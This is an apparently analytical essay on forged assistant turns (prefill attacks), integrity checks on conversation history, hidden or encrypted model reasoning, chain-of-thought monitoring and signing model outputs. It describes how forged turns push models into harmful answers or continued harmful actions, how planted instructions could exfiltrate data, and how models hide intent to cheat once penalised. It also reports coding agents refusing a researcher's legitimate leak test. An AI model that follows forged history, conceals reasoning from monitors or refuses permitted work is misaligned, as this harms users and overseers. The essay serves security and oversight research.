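Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured the effect with harmless questions, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each of 1,527 questions in seven wordings and, for each model, kept only those on which it made the same choice every time. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice as unfinished reasoning, an unfinished answer, or a complete earlier answer. When the text was a complete answer, a user message then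 asked for the model's final choice.

The researchers recorded whether a model resisted the forged text and whether it detected the forgery. A model counted as resisting if its final position did not match the forged text, even if it only hedged. It counted as detecting the forgery if, when asked directly, it said that some of the earlier text was not its own.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 9% of the complete forged answers but still followed some of those it detected (4% of all the forged answers). It resisted another 28% without detecting them. In total, it resisted about a third (9 − 4 + 28 = 33%) and adopted the forged position in the other two thirds, on questions where it had consistently chosen the opposite.

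Unfinished answers had a stronger effect. Opus 4.5 detected at most 35% of them, and it followed most of those anyway (28% of all unfinished answers). It resisted another 12% without detecting them, so it resisted at most 19% in total. This supports Anthropic's decision to refuse prefills, although the comparison covers one model with reasoning switched off. Many other models still accept prefills, and Wang and colleagues found 22 of them on OpenRouter.

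The experiment shows that a forged turn can change a model's answer, but its percentages don't predict how often a forged refund approval would work. A preference about games is easy to change, and a model might be less likely to abandon a refusal or exceed a shop's refund limit. Some of the effect may also come from the arguments in the forged text rather than from its assistant label.

Anthropic tested more serious situations in an automated audit of Mythos 5. Another model ran about 2,900 sessions from about 1,450 scenarios and could write assistant turns on Mythos 5's behalf. A third model scored the results. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to "full-turn prefill" as Sonnet 4.6, and more susceptible than Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview. It was also more willing to continue harmful actions that appeared in the forged history as its own idea. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body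 that tests advanced models, found the same tendency. Anthropic did not consider the tendency entirely new or actively dangerous.

Newer models are not always more resistant to prefills. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most of its alignment tests but was slightly more susceptible to them. These results date from June 2026, before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so they may not describe its current models.

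### Whether models recognise forged turns

A model would be harder to deceive if its input marked which turns the server had verified. Neither Anthropic nor Google documents such a marker. Anthropic's API can report dropped reasoning blocks, but only to the developer.

The model may still find indirect clues that an answer was forged. On Claude models that keep earlier reasoning in the prompt, a genuine answer often follows the reasoning that led to it, so missing reasoning can suggest that an answer was invented. However, the reasoning would also be missing if a developer had switched it off or moved the conversation from another model, so Claude can't reliably infer a forgery.

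Wang and colleagues tested recognition more carefully by replacing some assistant turns in existing conversations with text from other sources. Across 2,772 test items, Opus 4.6 did best of the 14 models when asked about tampering. Given a randomly chosen genuine turn and a randomly chosen replaced one, it would rate the replaced turn as more suspicious about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never objected, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

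Models may also deny writing a turn for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of the forged histories of serious misconduct, but the test had no genuine examples of such misconduct for comparison, so the model may have been rejecting the behaviour rather than recognising the forgery. On transcripts of programming tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to identify successful work as their own than failed work. Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successes. In some tests, Opus 4.5 relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the messages.

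Detecting a forgery and resisting it also seem to depend on different features of the text. When Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite forged reasoning in its own style, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but were not consistently better at resisting it. Resistance depended more on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference. A forger may therefore avoid detection by imitating the model's style, and the model may do little to resist a false statement it has no reason to dispute.

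In these tests, warning models that their history might contain forged text made them more likely to detect and resist it, but also more likely to mistake their own text for forgeries. In a long agent task, that could lead a model to discard correct earlier work.

Nguyen and colleagues found similar problems in ten openly available models. They used prefills to produce harmful answers that the models would otherwise have refused to give, then asked each model whether it had intended its answer. On average, the models' replies described 25.3% of these answers as intended, though the results depended heavily on how the question was worded. Three Qwen models almost always replied that no one had tampered with their answers, whether or not someone had.

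The researchers then trained models to answer the question about intent correctly. The training improved those answers but not the answers to the question about tampering. It also made most of the models more vulnerable to prefills, so teaching a model to report an attack afterwards does not necessarily help it resist one.

Software outside the model can enforce some limits without relying on the model to judge its own history. In October 2026, Anthropic restricted its web-fetching tool in Managed Agents to addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. The rule is meant to make it harder for an attacker to send private data to an outside website. An address that appears only in Claude's own output doesn't count, so an attacker could get an address opened by forging a user message but not by forging an assistant turn.

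## What the checks cost developers

The prefix check blocks legitimate edits along with forgeries, because both change the text before a reasoning block. Anthropic acknowledges that changing earlier context has legitimate uses and offers substitutes for the common ones. Developers who let Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK or Managed Agents handle the history don't have to change anything, but those who build the list of messages themselves do.

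### Which edits fail

The table covers requests for which Anthropic enforces the check. The results for example answers, edited chats and branches follow from the general rule. Anthropic documents most of the other results directly.

| What the developer wants to do | What fails | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open with invented example answers | Nothing, if the examples stay the same | No change needed |
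| Correct an earlier answer | All reasoning after it | Add a correction at the end |
| Let users edit their earlier messages | Reasoning after the edit, if the client keeps the later turns | Discard the later turns |
| Branch from an earlier point | Nothing | No change needed |
| Remove a secret | All reasoning after it first appears | Remove that reasoning too |
| Summarise old turns on the client | Reasoning in any recent turns kept word for word | Use server-side compaction, or summarise everything |
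| Add a reminder and later delete it | All reasoning after the reminder | Use a system message that expires |
| Add or remove a tool | All earlier reasoning | Announce the change in a later system message |
| Switch to another Claude model | Reasoning the new model can't read, without an error | Keep sending the full history |
| Switch to another company's model | All reasoning | No substitute |

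Developers often open a conversation with invented exchanges that show the model what form its answers should take. These come before any reasoning, so they pass the checks as long as the client resends them unchanged. But developers can't replace them with better examples partway through the conversation without losing the reasoning produced since.

Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that parcel 1182 will arrive on Friday, and the shop then learns that it will arrive on Monday. Before the checks, the developer could have edited the answer. Now the simplest fix is to add the correct day at the end of the prompt, which leaves the mistake in but matches what the customer read. If the developer edits the answer anyway, they lose the reasoning after it.

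If a user pastes a secret, such as a password, into the first message, the developer can remove it safely only by discarding all of the conversation's reasoning.

Anthropic expects client-side compaction to be the most common reason that developers need to change their code. Many programs summarise the older turns and keep the last few word for word. Claude produced the reasoning in those last few turns after reading the original messages, so the reasoning fails the check once a summary replaces those messages. OpenRouter points out that a client sending only a summary and the new user message never has this problem, because it returns no old reasoning. Anthropic's server-side compaction, still in beta, can keep recent turns word for word and prepare the summary while the agent continues working.

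Agent programs also insert temporary reminders, for example to read several files at once, and delete them before the next request. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a substitute, also in beta, in which the developer adds the reminder as a system message and marks it to expire at the next user message. After it expires, the model no longer receives the text and Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but the client must keep sending it word for word.

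Tool changes work similarly. A developer can declare all the tools at the start, hold some back and offer them later in a system message. If a tool becomes known only during the conversation, the system message can contain its full definition. During the beta, this doesn't work for tools that control a computer or browser, so the developer has to declare those at the start.

These substitutes make it harder to switch models, because some Claude models, including Sonnet 5, don't accept system messages in the middle of a conversation. The client has to leave the messages out when it calls such a model but keep them in its stored history. If it doesn't restore them when the conversation returns to a newer model, Anthropic counts their absence as an edit.

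Some edits are accidental. If a message links to an image and the website later serves a different file at the same address, the reasoning after that message fails the check. Anthropic explains that the check covers the bytes of the image, so a new address for the same file causes no problem.

### A system prompt that changes with every request

Suppose the developer's program writes the current time into the system prompt before each request so that the shop's chatbot can check whether the warehouse is still open. A customer asks about parcel 1182. The first request gives the time as 14:02:10. Claude reasons about the question and calls the lookup tool. The program runs the lookup, changes the time in the system prompt to 14:02:14 and sends everything back, including the reasoning block.

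The four-second difference makes the check fail. The server returns a 400 error that gives the block's position as `messages.1.content.0`, the first part of the second message, since the count starts at zero. Resending the request produces the same error, and rebuilding it only changes the time again. If the system prompt contained only the date, the developer might not see the error until a conversation ran past midnight.

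The developer could set the API to drop reasoning that fails the check. But the system prompt changes before every request, so every earlier block would fail, and Claude would always continue without its previous reasoning.

For a lasting fix, the developer moves the current time from the system prompt to a system message at the end of each request.

| Part of the second request | Before the repair | After the repair |
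|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's rules and the time 14:02:14 | The shop's rules |
| Messages from the first request | The customer's question | The customer's question and a system message with the time 14:02:10 |
| Claude's first response | Reasoning and tool call | Reasoning and tool call |
| New messages | The lookup result | The lookup result and a system message with the time 14:02:14 |
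| Outcome | Error 400 | Claude answers |

The program must put the new system message after the lookup result, because the API rejects one between a tool call and its result. When system messages conflict, Anthropic gives the later one precedence, so Claude should use 14:02:14.

The developer can mark these messages to expire so that old times don't accumulate in the prompt, but the program must still resend each one with its original time. If the program changed 14:02:10 to the current time, the reasoning after that message would fail the check, and the developer would have the original bug again.

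Anthropic trained Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to resist malicious instructions in tool results, and these models may ignore a system message placed directly after a tool result. Anthropic still recommends that position for reminders and similar notices, but it tells developers to put anything the user types during a tool loop in a user message.

Anthropic advises developers to save a few consecutive requests and compare each with the previous one, so that they find such edits before customers do. The system prompt, tools and shared messages should match byte for byte.

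### What edits and lost reasoning cost

The shop's developer was probably wasting money even without the check, because changing the system prompt defeats prompt caching. With caching on, the server saves its work on the beginning of a request and reuses it if the next request begins identically. Anthropic compares the tools first, then the system prompt, then the messages. A new time in the system prompt therefore forces the server to process the whole conversation again.

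Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, but $0.20 per million for tokens it reads from the cache. A history of 100,000 tokens costs $0.80 per request without the cache and $0.02 with it. Over 20 requests, the history costs $16 without the cache, or about $1.18 if only the first request is charged the full price. These figures leave out Claude's output, new messages and any extra charge for writing to the cache.

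The penalty for editing has grown as Anthropic has made cached tokens cheaper. Uncached input cost 10 times as much as cached input on Claude Fable 5 and costs 40 times as much on Fable 5.1 and 5.2. In October 2026, Anthropic halved the price of cached tokens on Sonnet 5.5, to a twentieth of the uncached input price.

Dropping a reasoning block changes the prompt from that position onward, so the server can't reuse its cached work on anything that follows. Any output Claude generates to replace the lost reasoning costs $40 per million tokens on Fable 5.2. Anthropic reports that dropping reasoning once, for example during compaction, has little effect, but that dropping it on every request can raise the cost of a task.

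Anthropic's own substitutes can also break the cache. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how the server can clear old tool results from a long prompt. By default, it does this when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and it keeps the three most recent tool calls and their results. The reasoning remains valid, but the server has to process and cache the changed part of the prompt again. Developers can set a minimum number of tokens to clear each time, so that the savings justify the extra processing.

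A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gives some idea of what happens when a model keeps losing its reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from April 2026, traces the bug to a change that engineers released on 26 March to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour of inactivity. The cached prompt would be gone by then anyway, so the program was supposed to clear old reasoning once and then go back to keeping all reasoning.

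Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, it cleared even the current turn's reasoning. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

The deletions also caused cache misses, and Anthropic believes these made some users reach their usage limits sooner than expected. Code reviews and automated tests had not caught the bug, and engineers needed more than a week to find its cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

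The complaints don't show how much harm the lost reasoning did by itself, because Anthropic had also lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from 4 March to 7 April. For most of the bug's two weeks, users therefore had another reason to notice worse answers. The bug was unrelated to the prefix check, which Anthropic introduced later. But a developer who edits the history on every request and has the API drop blocks that fail the check could have a similar problem, with requests succeeding while the agent's work gets worse.

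Anthropic presents continuity of reasoning and cheaper caching as benefits of keeping reasoning blocks consistent. The Claude Code bug supports both claims, at least indirectly. But developers could already get these benefits by returning the blocks and leaving the history unchanged. The check mainly forces them to notice when they haven't. Anthropic also counts the retained reasoning as input, and it takes up space in the model's context.

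### Software that loses reasoning

A developer can fail a provider's checks without deliberately editing the conversation history. In the forum post *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer describes an agent built with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework that can save sessions in a database. The agent crashed during tool use with a 400 error because a tool call had no thought signature. The developer suspected that ADK removed the signatures before saving the history and that the agent then reloaded and sent the incomplete version.

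Turning off the display of Gemini's thoughts didn't help, because Gemini 3 requires the signatures either way. The developer also tried Google's stored conversations, but the request failed because that service wasn't available through the global address the agent used. This is one user's report, and the diagnosis is unconfirmed, though it fits Google's strict rule for tool calls in the current turn. If it is right, Google's own framework failed to follow that rule.

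The substitutes can also fail in software between the developer and the provider. In July 2026, LiteLLM added tests that detect when a mid-conversation system message makes a session lose its cached prompt on Amazon Bedrock, after an incident in which the problem was visible only in the count of cached tokens. OpenRouter sends requests that contain expiring system messages only to providers that support them, so a developer who adopts Anthropic's repair may have fewer providers to choose from.

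### Moving to another provider

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have sole control over decrypting their own models' reasoning blocks, so other companies' models can't read them. A developer who moves a conversation to another company can take the visible text and tool calls, but not the reasoning.

Losing earlier reasoning by switching providers mid-conversation hardly matters in a short support chat, but an agent halfway through a long programming task may have to work out again why it rejected several approaches. The developer can still start the next task with any provider, so the dependence on one provider lasts only as long as the conversation.

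A developer can also switch a conversation from Claude to another company's model and back. According to Anthropic, Claude's earlier reasoning remains valid after the other model's turn, so the client should keep the reasoning blocks in its history while the other model is working.

Developers can remain dependent on a provider's interface for longer. Expiring reminders and mid-conversation tool changes use Anthropic's own formats, so a developer who supports several providers has to write and test separate code for Claude.

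OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning through its Responses API but not through Chat Completions, an older interface whose format many other companies have copied. Developers who stay with Chat Completions can switch to another provider more easily, but they can't send the model's reasoning back after a tool call.

In the OpenAI forum thread *`reasoning.encrypted_content` support for Chat Completions API?*, one developer calls the lack of support "a huge headache". Another replies that the older Chat Completions format has no place for separate reasoning items, and that adding them would break existing programs. The first developer points out that OpenAI has added new message roles before and could make the encrypted field optional. Programs that didn't request the field would keep working, so compatibility alone doesn't explain why OpenAI leaves it out.

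Developers who run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, avoid all these restrictions. They can read the reasoning as plain text, correct a mistake in it, delete a password from it or give it to a different model.

Edits still take these developers computing time, because a model processes each token based on the tokens before it and so has to reprocess everything after an edit. The developers also have to protect against forgery themselves, for example by keeping a public chatbot's history on their own server. Customers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company can change only what that company's interface allows.

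## What users and outside researchers can no longer see or verify

A provider can detect changes to a model's reasoning without hiding it, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer checks on context don't need secrecy either. In the notation used earlier for the prefix check, where h₂ is a hash of the earlier conversation, a provider could return the readable reasoning r₂ with

tag₂ = MAC(K, r₂, h₂, model, account)

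If the client changed r₂, edited an earlier message or moved the text to another account, the tag would no longer match. The client could read r₂ but couldn't compute a valid tag for anything else.

Readable reasoning would also make some attacks easier to notice. Someone resuming a run from a shared transcript could search the reasoning for planted instructions, and a developer could search it for passwords before publishing the transcript. Providers therefore need reasons other than preventing these attacks to hide the reasoning.

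### Why providers hide reasoning

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning from users. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company wanted the option of monitoring the reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. Monitoring works only if the reasoning is candid, so OpenAI chose not to train it to follow company policy or please users, and it didn't want the public to see reasoning that lacked this training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning has disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answers and gave users a summary.

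OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. OpenAI has also found that models often state plainly in their reasoning that they intend to cheat on a task. If developers directly penalise such reasoning in training, a model can learn to hide its intention and keep cheating. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists reasoning monitoring among the company's layers of defence.

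These findings are a strong reason not to train reasoning to look presentable, but a weaker reason to hide it, because OpenAI can monitor the reasoning whether or not customers can read it. Hiding it could indirectly discourage such training, since a company that publishes raw reasoning will receive complaints about it and may be tempted to train the offending parts away.

Five months after OpenAI chose to hide its model's raw reasoning, Anthropic chose to show Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) argues that seeing the reasoning would help users understand and check the model's answers. Anthropic's researchers had also looked for deception by finding contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers. However, Anthropic warned that attackers might study the reasoning to plan better jailbreaks. A much more speculative concern was that models might learn to hide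 some thoughts if they learned in training that people would read them. Anthropic encrypted only potentially harmful passages, on topics such as dangerous weapons, and expected to do so rarely. In the model's system card, it left open whether later models would follow the same approach.

Anthropic replaced the full text of Claude's reasoning with summaries when it released Claude 4. It now says that summaries provide the full benefit of the reasoning while "preventing misuse", by which it probably means distillation in large part. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot first collected examples of coding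 and tool use, and later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

The same report suggests that hiding reasoning offers only partial protection. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, about four fifths, and Anthropic says it targeted coding and tool use. A distiller can learn a good deal about both from visible answers and tool calls. DeepSeek's method also works when the original reasoning is hidden, although it produces only an imitation of that reasoning. Hiding the reasoning still makes copying harder and probably makes the copies worse.

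Of these reasons, preventing distillation still best explains why a provider would hide all reasoning from every customer. Poor readability would justify hiding reasoning only by default, since users could still be allowed to open the full text. *What Is Reasoning*, a developer's blog post from August 2026, says the reasoning of open-weight models can be long and confusing, and calls this a good reason to separate it from what users normally see. Harmful content would justify encrypting particular passages, as Anthropic did in 2025, if a filter could find them reliably.

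### What the summaries leave out

On Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, customers get no readable reasoning unless they request a summary. Anthropic says the main reason to leave the summary out is that the answer can start arriving sooner. No display setting returns the raw reasoning. On Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the readable reasoning are more detailed than the rest, which helps developers improve their prompts.

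Panfilov and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI's API also offered only a summary of the reasoning, written by a separate summariser. On programming problems, they found that Claude's reasoning was about five times as long as the summaries of it.

Any summary of that length omits detail, but a few also gave a wrong impression of how the model reached its answer. The researchers' main example is a problem from a 2025 mathematics contest, which asks for the smallest possible sum of distances from a point to the five corners of a pentagon. In the summary, Claude Opus 4.8 applies the law of cosines, identifies two right triangles and starts to set up coordinates. In the reasoning that the researchers recovered, the model describes the problem as a known one and gives the correct answer, 60, before calculating anything. It then tries to recall more and attributes the problem to a 2019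 contest.

The summary shows a derivation, but the reasoning suggests that the model remembered the answer. That difference might not matter to a teacher, but it would matter a great deal to someone testing whether the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

This is one example, not a measured rate. Panfilov and colleagues mention a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries, but they checked only 18 Opus 4.8 traces and 15 GPT-5.6 Sol traces by hand, all on problems from the same contest. In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the reasoning stated the answer before deriving it. The researchers count eight summaries that also stated the answer first, so most of the summaries were accurate on this point.

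The ninth, on a problem about two circles, also opens with the answer as printed in the paper. It differs in one phrase: the reasoning continues with "Let me verify by computing", while the summary has "Let me set up coordinates". A reader of the summary could mistake a check for the original derivation. The pentagon summary doesn't fit this count, so it is probably outside the set of 18.

Other summaries went wrong in different ways. One stated as fact an area that Opus 4.8 had guessed, with a question mark, and then abandoned. The summary gave the correct value two sentences later. In another example, GPT-5.6 Sol worked through a counting problem case by case and then briefly considered how to format the answer, but the summary covered only the formatting.

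The researchers attribute such errors to weaker models summarising the work of stronger ones. That is plausible, but the comparison depends on text the researchers recovered, which may differ from the original. They limited this risk by keeping only traces whose length was within 5% of what the API reported.

### What hidden reasoning costs users

Customers pay for the full reasoning even if they receive none of it. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost $0.40. If the model's summaries are about as condensed as those in the July tests, the customer gets a summary of about 2,000 tokens.

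Developers objected to this arrangement from the start. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) complained that OpenAI billed him for tokens he couldn't see. He called it "a big step backwards" to run a complex prompt without seeing how the model had evaluated it.

Customers can't count the hidden tokens either, so they have to trust the bill. The July extraction offers some reassurance, because the lengths of most recovered texts roughly matched the token counts.

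Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to share a log safely. If the reasoning were readable, a developer could black out a password and publish the rest. People could still read the altered block, though they couldn't use it to resume the run because it would fail the server's check. With encrypted reasoning, the developer can only keep or delete the whole block. Panfilov and colleagues recommend deleting every reasoning block before publication if the agent had access to any private information. Other people can then study what the agent did, but they can't continue the run with its original reasoning.

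A business also can't tell whether a block in its own logs contains a customer's address. Panfilov and colleagues argue that users lose track of their own data because they can't see what a hidden trace retained or how it affected the model's actions. The researchers want providers at least to disclose when personal information enters the hidden reasoning. A provider could do this by scanning the reasoning on its own servers and returning a warning with the block.

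Encrypted reasoning also makes audits difficult. Suppose the shop gives its chatbot a payment tool, and the chatbot pays a 400-euro refund despite the 50-euro limit. The shop's log contains the customer's messages, the tool call and an encrypted block. The manager can see that the model made the payment but may not be able to tell whether it misread the limit, relied on a false claim or followed a planted instruction. Several recent Claude models may refuse to reproduce their reasoning if the manager asks, and any explanation the model does give is new text written after the payment.

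In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna reports that he looked for the reasoning in his Claude Code logs and found a 600-character signature with no text beside it. He advises people to know this before they promise anyone an audit trail. His title is a little harsh, since the "extended thinking" display is a real summary, but he is right that it doesn't record the reasoning itself. He understood that customers could get the full text through an enterprise agreement. Anthropic says no display setting returns the full text, but that doesn't rule out private arrangements.

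Full reasoning wouldn't settle every audit either. When Anthropic still published full reasoning, it warned that models very often base decisions on factors they don't mention there. In the refund case, the reasoning might show that the model had misread the limit, but even if it looked harmless, something else could have influenced the payment.

### What outside researchers can study

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, outsiders could read the reasoning of leading commercial models. Panfilov and colleagues found agents reasoning about the grader that would score them and about their own alignment. The researchers believe their report is the first fully independent one of several such behaviours outside formal evaluations.

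They also found reasoning that people can barely follow, especially from GPT models. In one public session, GPT-5 was debugging a small operating system that failed to display its welcome message. Its reasoning broke down into fragments such as "But what overshadow", with stray quotation marks and occasional remarks that it was stuck. The extraction may have caused some of the garbling, but earlier research had reported similar language, and the length of another illegible GPT-5 trace matched the API's token count. If a fluent summary replaces text like this, readers can't tell how disordered the original was.

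The fixes that protected users' private data also ended this research, so skeptics can't use the same method to test the findings about summaries on new traces. The original project cost about $30,000 in API fees.

Safeguards can hinder research into the mechanism. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green recounts having to upload pictures of his driver's licence before OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would continue with his experiments. Codex and Claude Code later refused to help him extract confidential instructions, even though he was testing for a leak he intended to report. He switched to Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 model, which did help him. *What Is Reasoning* also describes a switch to Kimi, after the post's text triggered a safety filter that kept GPT-5.6 Terra from checking its spelling.

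Researchers can still read the reasoning of open-weight models. This helps answer general questions, such as whether reasoning predicts behaviour, but it can't show what a particular commercial model was reasoning about when it took a harmful action.

### Whether to encrypt reasoning at all

Panfilov and colleagues see arguments for and against encrypting reasoning. One argument for it is that a model can consider dangerous information on the way to a safe answer without giving that information to the user. If everyone could read the reasoning, the provider would have to filter it or train the model to avoid such topics even in its reasoning, and that training could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. This argument assumes that encryption keeps the reasoning secret, which it failed to do in July.

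The researchers cite as an argument against encryption the planted instructions and leaked credentials that users could not find. They also argue that the public could help with oversight, because a provider's safety staff can examine only a small share of conversations, while millions of users could notice strange reasoning in their own. Commercial motives aside, they think access to unredacted reasoning appears preferable for safety, but they consider whether to encrypt it an open question.

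One proposed compromise is to stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. Competitors would gain less from copying an outdated model, and researchers would have real commercial reasoning to study. But the findings might not hold for the newest models, where the risks are greatest, and an older model's reasoning can still contain dangerous information.

The provider would also have to limit the change to new reasoning, or to the account that produced the reasoning, because letting anyone decrypt old blocks would expose the private data in transcripts that people have already published. For new reasoning, it could go back to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet design, with readable text and a tag.

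Deleting the reasoning after each turn, an option in recent Qwen models, would solve much of the privacy problem but would not help with audits. If a refund were disputed, even the provider might have no reasoning to examine. During tool use, a stateless API would still have to send the client a reasoning block between calls, and the client could save it.

As another compromise, Anthropic mentioned in 2025 that it could train a model not to reveal its reasoning by default but always to answer truthfully when asked about it. A tester could then ask whether the model had recognised the pentagon problem. But outsiders would have to trust that the answer was honest, because only the provider could compare it with the reasoning.

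### Proving what a model said

Suppose a shop's chatbot promises a customer 400 euros and the shop later denies it. Anyone could fake the customer's screenshot, and the shop could have edited its own log. The AI provider might have a record, but not if the shop uses zero data retention. A message authentication code (MAC) on the answer would help the customer only if the provider cooperated, because checking it requires the provider's secret key. If the provider gave that key to a court and it became public, anyone could forge new MACs.

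The position is worse if the dispute is with the provider itself, for example over harmful advice, because only the provider can authenticate the evidence against it.

Anthropic's prefix check allows a limited test without help from its staff. An auditor could watch the customer's program send a saved conversation back to the API from the original account, with the check set to return errors. If the request succeeds, Anthropic's rules imply that the server recognises the latest reasoning block and that nothing before it has changed. The auditor could then change one earlier word and confirm that the request fails, which would show that the check was on.

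Like the prefix check, this test doesn't cover the latest answer, which may be the one in dispute, and it can't rule out invented turns. It also stops working if the provider retires the key or the model.

A public-key signature on each response would be a more direct solution. The provider could compute

σ = Sign(private key; model, time, hash(request), answer)

and return σ with the answer. Anyone could check σ with the provider's published key, so the shop couldn't turn the promise into a refusal unnoticed, and the provider couldn't easily disown an answer it had signed.

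The API would send σ to the shop, so the customer would have it only if the shop passed it on. To check the hash, the customer would also need the whole request, including the shop's confidential system prompt. The provider could avoid this by hashing the system prompt and each message separately, so that the shop could disclose the conversation alone. The provider would need to add a random value to each part before hashing, because otherwise someone could guess a short hidden message and check the guess by hashing it.

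How much σ proves depends on what it covers:

| What a court wants to know | σ covers only the answer | σ also covers the request |
|---|---|---|
| Did the provider's system return these exact words? | Yes | Yes |
| What did the client ask? | No | Yes, for the parts it discloses |
| Did the model write the earlier assistant turns? | No | Only if they have their own signatures |
| Did the client carry out a tool call? | No | No |
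| Is the answer true? | No | No |

The request matters because a client can get a model to write almost any harmless sentence by asking the model to repeat it. If a shop withheld its system prompt, a court couldn't rule out that the shop had used it to dictate the answer.

Even a fully disclosed request can mislead, because the person who sent it can choose which signed responses to show. If a model gives a certain bad answer 1% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). That person could then present one genuine response without disclosing the other 99.

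Signing would create new risks. Someone who stole the private key could produce convincing false transcripts, and a provider could disown a real transcript by falsely claiming that its key had been stolen. People would also find it harder to deny private conversations that leaked, so some customers might prefer unsigned responses.

A signature on the answer would leave the reasoning hidden, but the provider could also sign a commitment to the reasoning. It would hash the full reasoning together with a random value, include the hash in the signed data and store the random value inside the encrypted block. The hash alone would reveal nothing useful. If a court later ordered disclosure, the provider could decrypt the customer's saved copy of the block, even if it had deleted its own. The court could then hash the disclosed text and random value and compare the result with the signed hash. Without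 the commitment, the court would have to trust the provider that the decrypted text was the original.
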